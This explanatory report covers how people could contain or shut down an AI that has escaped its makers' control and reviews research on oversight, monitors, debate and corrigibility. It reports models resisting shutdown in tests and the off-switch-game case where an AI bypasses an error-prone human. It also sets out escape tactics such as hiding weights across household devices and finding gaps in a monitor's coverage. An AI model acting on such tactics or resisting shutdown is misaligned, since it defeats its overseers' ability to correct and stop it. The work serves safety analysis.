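Copies of an AI on different machines need a network to spread and to work together. Shutting down the internet is difficult because it consists of roughly 200,000 separately managed networks, whose routers constantly announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the operators of the largest networks, which form the backbone, withdrew these announcements at the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. Facebook accidentally did this to its own network in October 2021, and its services were unreachable for about six hours. To do this everywhere, the US government would need control of backbone companies in several countries, and automatic systems might start reversing the change.

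It might be easier to attack the domain name system, which translates names such as "example.com" into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine are based in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. If they all shut down their servers, most lookups would fail after about a day, when the copies stored elsewhere expired. People would find the web almost unusable, but an AI could keep a list of the numerical addresses and still connect to other machines.

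People could also try to physically disconnect the internet. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points, where networks meet, and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 undersea cables in use or planned, as well as satellites and private links between large companies. Vermeer believes nobody could disconnect all of it in time to matter.

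A partial shutdown would slow copying much more than coordination. A 1.5 TB model takes about 3 hours and 20 minutes to send at one gigabit a second and two weeks at 10 megabits a second. A short instruction arrives almost immediately at either speed. A shutdown could also stop copies whose parts run in different buildings, because the parts have to exchange results for every token.

Even without the internet, each complete copy of the AI would keep running where it was. People would still have to remove the copies, and organise that work offline while payments, hospitals and emergency services struggled. Facebook's engineers faced a smaller version of this problem in 2021, when an outage also disabled internal tools they needed to fix it.

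### Sending AI after AI

Vermeer thinks specialised AI tools are somewhat more likely to work than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but nobody has built them. His colleague Edward Geist came up with the idea of "digital vermin", programs that spread from machine to machine and use up computing power on pointless calculations. They would not need to recognise the rogue AI, because they would take computing power from every program on a machine, including those the machine's owner needed.

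A "hunter/killer AI" would be more selective, breaking into machines to look for the rogue AI and delete it. It might need as much freedom to act as the rogue AI to keep up as its opponent adapts, and people might then lose control of the hunter too. Strict limits would reduce that risk but could make the hunter too weak to win. Like any AI on the defenders' side, it would at least have far more hardware than its opponent.

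There is a modest precedent for using one self-spreading program to remove another. In August 2003, somebody released Welchia, a worm that entered Windows computers through the same flaw as an earlier worm called Blaster, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia's search for new machines created so much traffic that it clogged networks and disrupted check-in at Air Canada, and administrators then had to remove it too. A capable AI might also change its behaviour in response to such an attack, which Blaster could not do.

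Vermeer suggests sending the hunters first, then shutting down the internet to keep the AI from spreading again, and using the pulse only as a last resort. The hunters would have to finish most of their work before the shutdown, because they would travel over the same networks as the AI.

### Making sure that it is gone

After a successful shutdown, people would still have to decide when to switch everything back on. Gruetzemacher therefore distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it. If people restore power and networks while copies remain, they will face the same AI again, and it may have learned from its first attempt.

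He imagines an AI that divides its weights among household devices before a shutdown and leaves behind a simple program that follows the news and restarts the AI once people begin to relax. A 1.5 TB model spread over two million devices would take up 750 kilobytes on each, less than many photographs. Even with 100 spare copies of every piece, each device would have to store only 75 megabytes. Running the model would take far more memory and time than hiding it.

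Gruetzemacher thinks hunters and vermin would be more useful at this stage than at the height of the emergency, because they can't cut off an AI's supplies as quickly as a shutdown can. People could be nearly certain of stopping the AI only if they replaced the affected computers and network equipment or left the networks off permanently. He doubts they would do either unless the damage had already come close to threatening humanity's existence.

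### Four rehearsals of a crisis

All these measures require somebody to recognise that an AI is responsible. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency that RAND ran four times in 2025. Across the four runs, 50 participants played the president's senior national security advisers. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

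In the first half of the two-hour exercise, a cyberattack struck vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread around the world, and were taking over factories. The agents' motives were unknown.

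The players' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. A rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time, so blaming the wrong culprit in the first week might have ruined the response needed a week later.

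Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. All four groups wanted to shut down machines that might be infected, but they didn't know which were most at risk or whether the government could organise it. When they learned that an AI was responsible, every group wanted to counterattack, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some players thought civilians might destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

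The exercise shows what experienced officials would ask for, but it didn't test whether any of their measures would work. They also got a firm answer after a week, which was optimistic. In July's attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took ten days from the start of the attack to announce its involvement, even though its agents were running on its own hardware. An AI could gain more time by leaving false evidence that pointed to a foreign government.

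### What a shutdown would cost

In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. That outage had a known cause and remedy, but a deliberate shutdown to stop an AI might affect far more machines and have no clear end.

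The world produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day. An internet shutdown that stopped a tenth of that would cost $30 billion a day, or $420 billion over two weeks. The botnet Dario Amodei imagines would do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a two-week shutdown might cost as much as the attack it was meant to stop.

Leaders would therefore need to be fairly sure that something worse was coming. Suppose a catastrophe would cost *L* and has a probability *p*, and a shutdown that costs *C* has a chance *r* of preventing it. In purely financial terms, the shutdown is worthwhile if *p* × *r* × *L* is greater than *C*. If the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion and a $420 billion shutdown has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it, *p* has to be above 8.4 per cent. If the economy came to depend three times as heavily on the systems that were switched off, *p* would have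 to be above 25 per cent, even if the danger were no smaller.

AI is likely to make a shutdown more harmful, as Nicolas Papernot warned in NDTV's report. Once a hospital uses AI to schedule operations and order medicines, a shutdown stops those functions too. Staff can go back to doing the work by hand only if enough of them still know how.

Gruetzemacher suggests that people should take a measure roughly when the damage from the incident exceeds the damage the measure would cause. This is a sensible guide to proportion, but counting only damage that has already happened would be dangerous. If an AI's total harm doubled every day, it would be only an eighth of the threshold three days before reaching it, and a shutdown would still take time to work.

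He would also reduce the harm from a shutdown by preparing food, medical supplies and backup power in advance. Leaders who expected people to get through a shutdown would be more willing to order one, and an AI considering a takeover would have more reason to believe they would do so. Robots could be built with hardware that requires regular cryptographic permission from people to keep operating. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* points out that defences able to stop a superintelligence during an attack would also protect against people who used an obedient one to seize power.

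Even if none of them were hostile, AI systems run by different companies might react to one another so quickly that they disrupted a market or a power grid before anyone could intervene. For these cases Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which interrupt a system automatically when it passes a set limit, like those that halt trading on stock exchanges during a crash. They cost little and are easy to reset. He would rarely use automatic triggers for the most severe shutdowns, because a false alarm could itself be catastrophic.

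### The dispute over compulsory kill switches

In 2026, politicians in the United States and Britain proposed laws that would settle some of this in advance. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the US bill on shutdown mechanisms, the AI Kill Switch Act, in July, but it had stalled by September. It would fine companies up to $2 million a day for violations, rising to $20 million if they defied an emergency order from the Secretary of Homeland Security, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

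Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyberattack. He also fears that companies would do only what the law required and stop competing on safety. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point sees a more basic problem. She says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that AI already runs on phones, laptops and many kinds of network, and "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down".

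One of Anthropic's co-founders told the BBC that kill switches may need to be compulsory, according to NDTV. Anthropic can already turn off Claude on its own servers, so a law would add little to its technical power, but it would make every company build and maintain a shutdown mechanism and let the government act if a company hesitated. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, worries that talk of kill switches encourages the idea that AI will develop a will of its own. He considers people's growing dependence on AI a more concrete danger.

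The US government has already forced a shutdown without a kill-switch law. In 2026, it used an export-control order to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, fearing that hackers would use Mythos to find security flaws. Anthropic had no way to separate US users from the rest, so it disabled the models for everyone, as Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* recounts. The case shows that a government can quickly stop a model that its maker runs, but the order would not have stopped a copy running on somebody else's server.

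In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Data centres would have to install the equipment for this and hold regular exercises, and could challenge an order in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Eleven MPs supported the amendment. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that in September Lord Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net".

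The UK government rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for dangerous AI. It argued that blocking dangerous models in Britain would achieve little if they remained available or other countries developed them, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good objection to the idea that Britain could protect itself alone, but it is less convincing when the dangerous system is running in a British data centre, where a foreign government would have no authority to turn it off.

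On 16 September, the US Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, although Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a bill of the same name eight days later. Kill switches were still proposals on 20 October, when Frazier (2026) warned in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remained dangerously unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The European Union's AI Act requires a stop button or similar procedure for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, but this requirement does not apply yet. It also assumes that the person pressing the button controls the system.

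### Measures for each degree of separation

Most kill-switch proposals apply to an AI before separation, while its maker or a known data centre still runs it. After separation, how useful each measure is depends on where the AI has gone.

| Measure | 1. Other people's computers | 2. Many devices, no central point | 3. Hardware that machines maintain | 4. Hardware in space | 5. Unrecognised hardware |
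|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order the owner or host to switch it off | Works once someone finds the machine | Works one device at a time | Nobody inside to obey | Works if the operator still has control | Nobody to order |
| Cut the local power | Works, and may affect neighbours | Too many places at once | Requires force against its power plants | Impossible from the ground, as it uses sunlight | Unknown |
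| Clean devices and repair security holes | Prevents reinfection | Slow, and probably leaves some copies | Helps only to protect other machines | Helps only to protect other machines | Helps only to protect other machines |
| Shut down the internet | Slows copying, but the copy keeps running | Stops copies split between buildings | Isolates it only if it has no network of its own | Little effect if it has its own radio links | Unknown |
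| Set off an electromagnetic pulse | Far more harm than cutting the power | Destroys an unknown share of devices | May fail if the machines are shielded | Could damage other satellites too | Unknown |
| Send a hunter AI | Could search suspected machines | Best suited to this case, but untested | Needs a way into its network | Needs a radio link that the AI has not blocked | Cannot search what nobody recognises |

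## Whether oversight can last as the gap in ability widens

People would need emergency measures only if they had failed to correct an AI while it was still within reach. Correcting it requires oversight that works even when the AI is far more capable than its overseers. Some computer scientists say they can prove that no method of overseeing such an AI is completely reliable, and others have tried to measure how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability widens.

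### A proof from the halting problem

The best-known proof is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021). The Max Planck Society announced the study in *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, which calls controlling such machines "fundamentally impossible".

The proof builds on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can do this correctly in every case. If one could, a programmer could use that program, the Predictor, to write a second program, the Contrarian. The Contrarian would take any program's code as input and use the Predictor to predict whether that program would stop when given its own code. It would then do the opposite, running forever if the prediction was "stop" and stopping if the prediction was "run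 forever". If the Contrarian were given its own code, it would do the opposite of what the Predictor predicted for it, so the Predictor would be wrong in at least one case.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm. Suppose a program called Harm could determine, for every program and every input, whether running the program on that input would hurt people. For any program *T*, we could write a new one that first runs *T* where it can't affect anything and then, if *T* stops, hurts people. The new program is harmful exactly when *T* stops, so Harm could be used to determine whether any program stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

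This result extends to superintelligence if such a machine could run any program that a computer can run, and if at least one of the things it could do would harm people. A guard that lets the machine act if and only if its action is harmless would need a procedure that can always tell whether a program will harm people. No such procedure can exist, so nobody can build a perfect guard.

People may be unable to tell whether even a short program is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and does something forbidden if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program would pass every practical test.

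### What the proof leaves open

Although the proof rules out any single method that judges every program correctly, it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept the general result but point out that engineers could build systems entirely from operations they have proved safe and require every system to stop after a finite time. Alfonseca and colleagues agree that such proofs work for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, but think the restrictions would make a superintelligence useless for the problems people want it to solve. A proof may also stop applying if the system changes itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that such a system needs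 a new proof after every change, and is already acting while somebody works it out.

The proof also doesn't depend on how intelligent the machine is, so it applies to ordinary software too. Alfonseca and colleagues remark that nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't start a nuclear war, yet people use phones every day without worrying. They think it is unclear whether people could be as confident about a superintelligence. They expect a small error rate even in the best case.

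People can choose which errors to risk, however. A guard that blocks everything never lets a harmful program through, and the proof applies only to a guard that must also allow every harmless one. Pérez-Acle shows that a useful guard can instead work from a list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, as long as a computer can check what is on the list. He also ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and found that the difficulty comes from programs designed to defeat the guard, not from typical ones. This is reassuring for ordinary software, but less so for an AI trying to get past its overseers, because it could write such programs.

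A time limit makes every case decidable, since the guard can watch the program run in isolation until the limit. But Pérez-Acle proves that a guard that is always right can't do much better, because some programs will force it to run for about as long as the limit. Such a guard also needs about as much memory as the programs it checks. An overseer much smaller than the AI must therefore make some mistakes or leave some cases undecided.

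Cutting the power doesn't require predicting what a program will do, so people could do it on suspicion alone. The halting problem is about whether a program would stop if left alone, and any program stops when its machine loses power. If people waited for certainty, they might be too late, because watching a program can never prove that it will keep following a rule, and can prove that it has broken one only after the fact.

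### Ratings for overseers and escapers

If perfect oversight is impossible, the important questions are how often imperfect oversight fails and whether it fails more often as AI improves. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated this by treating oversight as a game between two AI models. The "Guard" tries to keep control, and the "Houdini" tries to get past it. The researchers had models of different abilities play against one another, then gave each model a chess-style rating in each role.

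The Guard's predicted chance of winning a game is 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400)), where the gap is the Houdini's rating minus the Guard's. The chance is 50 per cent when the ratings are equal, 24 per cent at a gap of 200, about 9 per cent at 400, and 1 per cent at 800.

These ratings measure skill at the game, which may differ from general ability. A very weak model can't play at all, and two perfect players of noughts and crosses wouldn't play any better if they were more intelligent. Between those extremes, the researchers assume that skill at the game rises linearly with general ability, possibly faster in one role than in the other. They measured general ability with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

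They used four games:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | What greater general ability changed | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one player who is secretly eliminating them | Both roles improved, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right | The judge improved, but the debaters stayed about the same | 51.7% |
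| Backdoor Code | A reviewer must spot a hidden flaw in a computer program | Both roles improved, the attacker faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop a fictional company's AI from escaping over five simulated months | The monitor improved, but the escaping AI stayed about the same | 9.4% |

The Debate result looks far better than the others partly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In Backdoor Code, more capable attackers did better mainly because more of their flaws worked. The reviewer was no more likely to miss a working flaw if a stronger model had written it. In Wargames, a third model invented the outcome of each side's plans, so the result measures skill at telling an escape story more than skill at escaping. The 9.4 per cent for Wargames is close to the formula's 9 per cent by coincidence, because the table uses the gap in general ability, not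 game ratings.

All four estimates also go beyond the data. They are for a gap of 400 points, but the models' general ratings ran only from 1103 to 1377, a gap of 274. People have no such rating, and neither does a superintelligence, so the formula can't be used to estimate how well people would oversee one. The study does show that an overseer's prospects depend on the task. They are better where finding a fault is easier than hiding one, and where extra ability helps the overseer more than the AI.

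### Overseeing in steps

The estimates in the table already assume that the Guard gets help. Several AI companies hope to have a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee an even stronger one. Engels and colleagues calculated how many steps would work best. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

If the AI is 400 points above its overseer in general ability and the game favours neither role, direct oversight succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Adding an intermediate model splits the gap into two steps of 200 points. Each step succeeds 24 per cent of the time, so both steps succeed only about 6 per cent of the time, which is worse than direct oversight.

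Now suppose the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Direct oversight then succeeds half the time. With an intermediate model, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step and wins 76 per cent of the time, so both steps succeed about 58 per cent of the time. Using four steps would lower this to 52 per cent. A chain of overseers can therefore extend an existing advantage but can't create one. The calculation assumes that a model that passes one step can be trusted in the next, and that failures are independent, although an intermediate model might share the flaws of the model it oversees.

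### Helping a weaker judge

Most of the follow-up work in 2026 has been on debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides so that each exposes the other's errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about. Each human judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The judges did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer, which was sometimes false.

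The judges started below 50 per cent partly because the study included many people with mistaken beliefs about the subject. Debate corrected some of those beliefs, but the judges were still wrong more than 40 per cent of the time. A weighted vote among several judges was right 65.3 per cent of the time. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79, although that fall could be due to chance.

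*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate on coding and logic problems helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising a correct answer and the judge checked the critic's claims. One independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the AIs worked through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. This helped the weakest judge by 6.3 per cent on average but slightly hurt stronger judges, apparently because the conflict was more informative for them.

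These results suggest that better methods can partly make up for a gap in ability. But researchers could score the judges only because they already knew the right answers. If an AI proposed a new drug or a plan for the economy that no human could assess, nobody would know whether a debate had led the judges to the truth or just made them more confident.

### When the AI thinks faster

A more capable AI may also be much faster, which makes oversight harder even when people could understand everything it does. If a model writes 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words, and a person reads four words a second, the person needs almost 19 hours to read what the model writes in one hour. Keeping up with a thousand copies would take about 19,000 people reading without pausing to rest or think.

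Automatic monitors can keep up with an AI, but small gaps in their coverage add up quickly. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) considers a monitor that covers 99 per cent of the ways a system can affect the world. If the system's actions are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* actions escapes the monitor is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which passes 50 per cent at 69 actions. A person who acts every ten minutes takes eleven and a half hours to perform 69 actions, but an AI that acts every second takes just over a minute. This result depends heavily on the actions being independent. An AI that repeats a few routine actions might never get past the monitor, while one looking for a gap would probably find it sooner.

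Engels and colleagues use similar reasoning to define a "half-life" of control, the time after which people are as likely as not to have lost it. If each risky decision an AI makes carries the same risk, halving how often it makes them doubles the half-life. People could therefore gain time by letting an AI make fewer risky decisions, even if they couldn't make each one safer.

Another approach, proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), is to train an automatic overseer on a responsible person's past decisions. The overseer could block or limit an action as fast as the AI proposed it, but only the person could approve one. A wrong refusal would then cause a delay, which is usually easier to accept than a wrong approval. However, the overseer is itself an AI that somebody has to oversee. Waiting for approval would also hold the AI to the person's pace, and its owners would be tempted to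 remove the wait if competitors had none.

Before separation, the makers can at least pause the AI while they catch up.

### A stop that the AI accepts

If nobody can reach an AI's hardware or cut off its power, people can stop it only by asking, and it has to agree. Whether it agrees depends largely on what its makers built into it beforehand.

Nate Soares, Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues introduced the term corrigibility in a 2015 paper for an AI's disposition to accept correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements:

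1. The AI tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off.
2. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it develops.

Two traits of a corrigible AI would matter most if people could not reach its hardware. It would keep the means of shutting it down in working order, for example by fixing a failed radio receiver so that people could still send a shutdown command. It would also make any system it built corrigible.

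It is hard to give an AI goals that produce this behaviour. One idea is to compensate it for shutting down. If it expects 100 points from continuing its work, it also gets 100 for stopping, so it has no reason to resist. But it then has no reason to protect the shutdown button either. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes another flaw in a simple version of this idea. Suppose one route to the AI's goal passes the button and is worth 80 points whether or not somebody presses it, while another avoids the button and is worth 100. The AI will take the second route. *Human Control* (2023) adds that a compensated AI may build other systems that don't obey shutdown instructions, because it does nothing to prepare for such an instruction.

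According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), Soares and his colleagues proved that the designs they considered failed one of their requirements, which concerned new agents that the AI creates, and concluded that the problem of corrigibility was still wide open. Later researchers have claimed progress. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to modify any goal so that the AI accepts shutdown, with an extension meant to cover new agents.

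### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) tries to give an AI its own reason to let people switch it off. In the game, a robot aims to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can take a planned action without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human knows which case is true, she will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the human's decision is based on information the robot lacks.

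This holds for any numbers, as long as the human always chooses correctly. If *U* is the value of the action, deferring is worth the average of max(*U*, 0), which is never less than the value of acting or of stopping. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident in its own judgment, and can disappear if the robot thinks the human makes mistakes. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −20 while the robot's confidence that the action is good varies. The human is assumed to be as likely to block a good action as to allow a bad one.

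| Robot's confidence | Acting without asking | Deferring to a perfect human | Human error rate at which deferring stops being best | What the robot does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | +6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | +7 | +9 | 18% | Acts without asking |
| 99% | +9.7 | +9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |
| 100% | +10 | +10 | 0% | Acts without asking |

If the robot is 90 per cent confident and the human errs a quarter of the time, deferring is worth only 6.25, so the robot estimates that it would do better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is a better judge than the toddler of what it should do, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. A superintelligence might see all of humanity in the same way. As the gap in ability widens, the AI may become more confident about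 what people want and less confident in their judgement, and both changes weaken its reason to defer.

Separation would further weaken an AI's incentive to let people switch it off. In the off-switch game described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human knows what the robot proposes to do. People might know very little about the plans of an AI on distant hardware. They would then make more mistakes about whether to stop it, and the AI would know this. The AI might also have other ways to learn what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that a robot with another source of information could disable its switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

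Designers can't solve this by making the AI permanently unsure, because an AI that doubts everything is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the AI has more actions to choose from. The argument also applies only to an AI that is already trying to do what is best for people. An AI that only wanted to make paper clips would learn nothing useful from a human's decision to stop it.

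### How hard accepting a stop would be

Thorstad is more optimistic. He argues that arguments for expecting AIs to resist shutdown often overlook the difference between wanting to continue and wanting to continue after being asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He adds that an urgent request to stop is evidence that something terrible may happen otherwise, so an AI that cared even moderately about people should take it seriously. He grants that AIs will not always do what people want, but thinks this is far from showing that an AI would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

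In the tests Thorstad reviews, some leading models resisted shutdown to finish a task, though clearer instructions greatly reduced or eliminated this in most of them.

Thorstad also worries that making AIs easier to stop may make them perform worse. One method trains an AI to have no preference about how long it runs. In a simple computer game, such an agent collects as many coins as it can in whatever time it has, but is as likely to choose a short game as a long one. It therefore misses coins that an ordinary agent would stay to collect. Thorstad thinks this loss may be too great to accept without better evidence that AIs would resist being stopped in a real catastrophe.

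His argument works best while developers can still retrain a model that ignores requests, because they don't need to build every safeguard in advance. Once nobody can reach the hardware, developers can correct the AI only if it lets them. Rehearsing shutdowns beforehand would prove little, since the AI might comply only while it waited for a better opportunity to resist. The only conclusive test would be to order it to stop when people had no way to force it to.
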